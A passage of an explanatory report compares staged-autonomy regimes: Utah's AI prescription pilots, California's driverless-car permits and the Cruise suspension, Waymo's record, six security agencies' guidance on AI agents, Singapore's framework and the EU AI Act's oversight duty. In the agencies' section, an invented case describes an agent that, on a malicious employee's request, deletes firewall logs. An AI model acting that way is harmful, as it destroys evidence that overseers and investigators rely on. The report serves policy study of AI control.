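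Responsibility is also disputed. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, but injured patients can still sue the company. Nolla's terms are stricter, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

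Federal law may still be an obstacle, because a state can't waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether its system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration. Meanwhile the programme is growing, and in its slides the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

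### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) divides the introduction of driverless cars into three permits. Each requires different evidence:

| Permit | Who can intervene | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver in the car | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, driver training and $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover |
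| Testing without a driver | A remote operator with a communication link | Certification that the car can drive itself where the company plans to test it, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | Remote staff, with members of the public using the car | A definition of where and when the car can operate, test results and a data recorder |

A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

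This sequence has no advice stage. A system that suggested each turn of the wheel and waited for approval would be useless in traffic, because the driver would still have to decide everything just as quickly. Developers instead let the car act from the start, with a person behind the wheel to take over. They also used recorded drives to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, which provides some of the same evidence as shadow mode.

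A supervising driver has a harder job in one respect than a doctor who approves prescriptions, because the driver can't take another minute to decide and must notice a problem and react while the car is moving. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to guard against complacency. Safety in the first stage of testing therefore depends on the driver's attention, much as human approval depends on the reviewer's.

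In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring companies to test ordinary cars for at least 50,000 miles with a driver before testing them without one, and for at least another 50,000 miles before deployment. Testing for 50,000 miles is enough to find frequent faults, but it is about 1.3% of the 3.9 million injury-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a company would need to compare its cars' injury rate with that of human drivers. The proposal also called for a safety case, which could cover rare events that the test miles can't.

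### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night. This partial withdrawal of autonomy reduced the number of people at risk while the investigation continued.

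On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further. It tried to pull over because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and engineers had programmed it to pull over after side impacts as a safety measure.

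On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, so it fell back two stages but did not have to stop all its work. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

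The regulator took 22 days to impose the suspension. A software trigger could have acted within minutes, but the regulator had to learn what had happened from the company it regulated. Requiring the company to hand over the complete recording automatically after any injury would have shortened the delay and made it harder to leave anything out.

### Waymo's record and what it leaves open

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now has much better safety evidence than Cruise did. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles with no one behind the wheel. Waymo reports that they had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo chose the human benchmark, and such comparisons depend on how many minor crashes people fail to report. But serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, and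 Waymo publishes data that outside researchers can check.

The same record provides little evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance, so even zero deaths would not have shown that the cars had a lower rate of fatal crashes.

A good average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo first tried to fix the problem. Such events are too rare to affect the total crash rate much, but they could kill a child. The federal recall system allowed Waymo to correct this one behaviour without taking every car off the road.

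Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. The notices give regulators evidence of dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash, and this evidence comes from the police rather than the company.

### What six security agencies recommend

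No permit system exists for most AI agents. The closest thing to an official account of how to introduce agents is the joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national security agencies released in May 2026. The agencies recommend deploying an agent in phases and increasing its access and autonomy over time. They also advise organisations to evaluate the agent continuously and use the results to decide when to expand its role and when to reduce its autonomy after failures.

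The agencies also want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An organisation then doesn't have to rely on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential.

Several other recommendations put limits around this process:

- Software should stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself.
- The agent should stop and pass the case to a person when it is uncertain.
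- A person must approve any request to delete logs, and the agent should have no power to change them.
- Unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce the agent's permissions.
- Developers should separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which resembles the distinction between analysis and action.

An invented case in the guidance shows why the log rule is useful. A company gives an agent broad access so it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the company loses evidence it might need to investigate an attack.

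The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. Using several agents offers less protection if they share a model, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

The largest gap in the guidance is that the agencies don't suggest any threshold for moving to the next phase, such as an error rate, a number of cases or a length of time. They also don't define "low-risk" or explain how well human reviewers must perform. An organisation could move to the next phase after ten successful actions or after 10,000 and still be following the guidance. The agencies could have asked organisations to write down and explain their own threshold before each phase. A single threshold for every agent would make little sense, because a wrong payment does much more harm than a wrong calendar entry.

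A second difficulty is that the approach depends on evaluation, and the agencies warn that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They therefore advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. Taken strictly, that advice would stop autonomy from expanding long before an agent could approve a large payment, and the agencies don't say what evidence would lead them to relax it.

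### Singapore's framework and the EU's oversight duty

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Like the six agencies, it recommends a gradual rollout, which an organisation can control by limiting who may use the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. The authority also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

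The two documents differ mainly in emphasis. The six agencies write as security specialists and tell organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work. Singapore's framework is more open to wider use if an organisation has considered the possible harm and whether it can reverse the agent's actions. It also puts more emphasis on automation bias, and advises organisations to train reviewers and check whether their oversight works. Neither document sets a numerical threshold for giving an agent more autonomy.

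Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. Companies will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. The amount of oversight must suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting.

The article doesn't require stages. A company could give a high-risk agent considerable autonomy from the first day if people could supervise it effectively and intervene. The article does include one fixed rule, which applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the second check helps only if that person doesn't simply accept the first person's decision.

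The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Who has to prove what, and who can check

| | Who has to provide the evidence | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilots | The company | The AI office and the licensing agency | The agreements, status reports and summary results |
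| California's driverless cars | The company | The DMV and, for passenger services, the Public Utilities Commission | Permits, crash reports and some companies' mileage data |
| Six-agency guidance | The organisation using the agent | The same organisation | Whatever it chooses to publish |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation using the agent | The same organisation | Whatever it chooses to publish |
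| Article 14 | The company that supplies the system | Often the supplier itself at first, with authorities able to check | Some registration details, but not the full technical file |

Utah and California both require a company to apply before its system can act, so the burden of proof begins with the company. California then requires a new permit for each stage, while Utah approves all three phases in one agreement and officials judge whether the results justify moving to the next. Utah can legally end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but critics who want the pilot to stop still have to persuade the state. The American College of Physicians instead wants the company to provide independent proof before each reduction in review.

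Driving has better public evidence than medicine, partly because crashes are easier to count than bad prescriptions. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and often a police report. A patient whose blood pressure medicine should have changed may have a stroke months later without anyone connecting it to the renewal. Utah asks Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, which will miss many such cases. Linking the pilot's records to later hospital visits would show more, and comparing its patients with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same medicines would help separate the AI's mistakes from the ordinary course of the illness.
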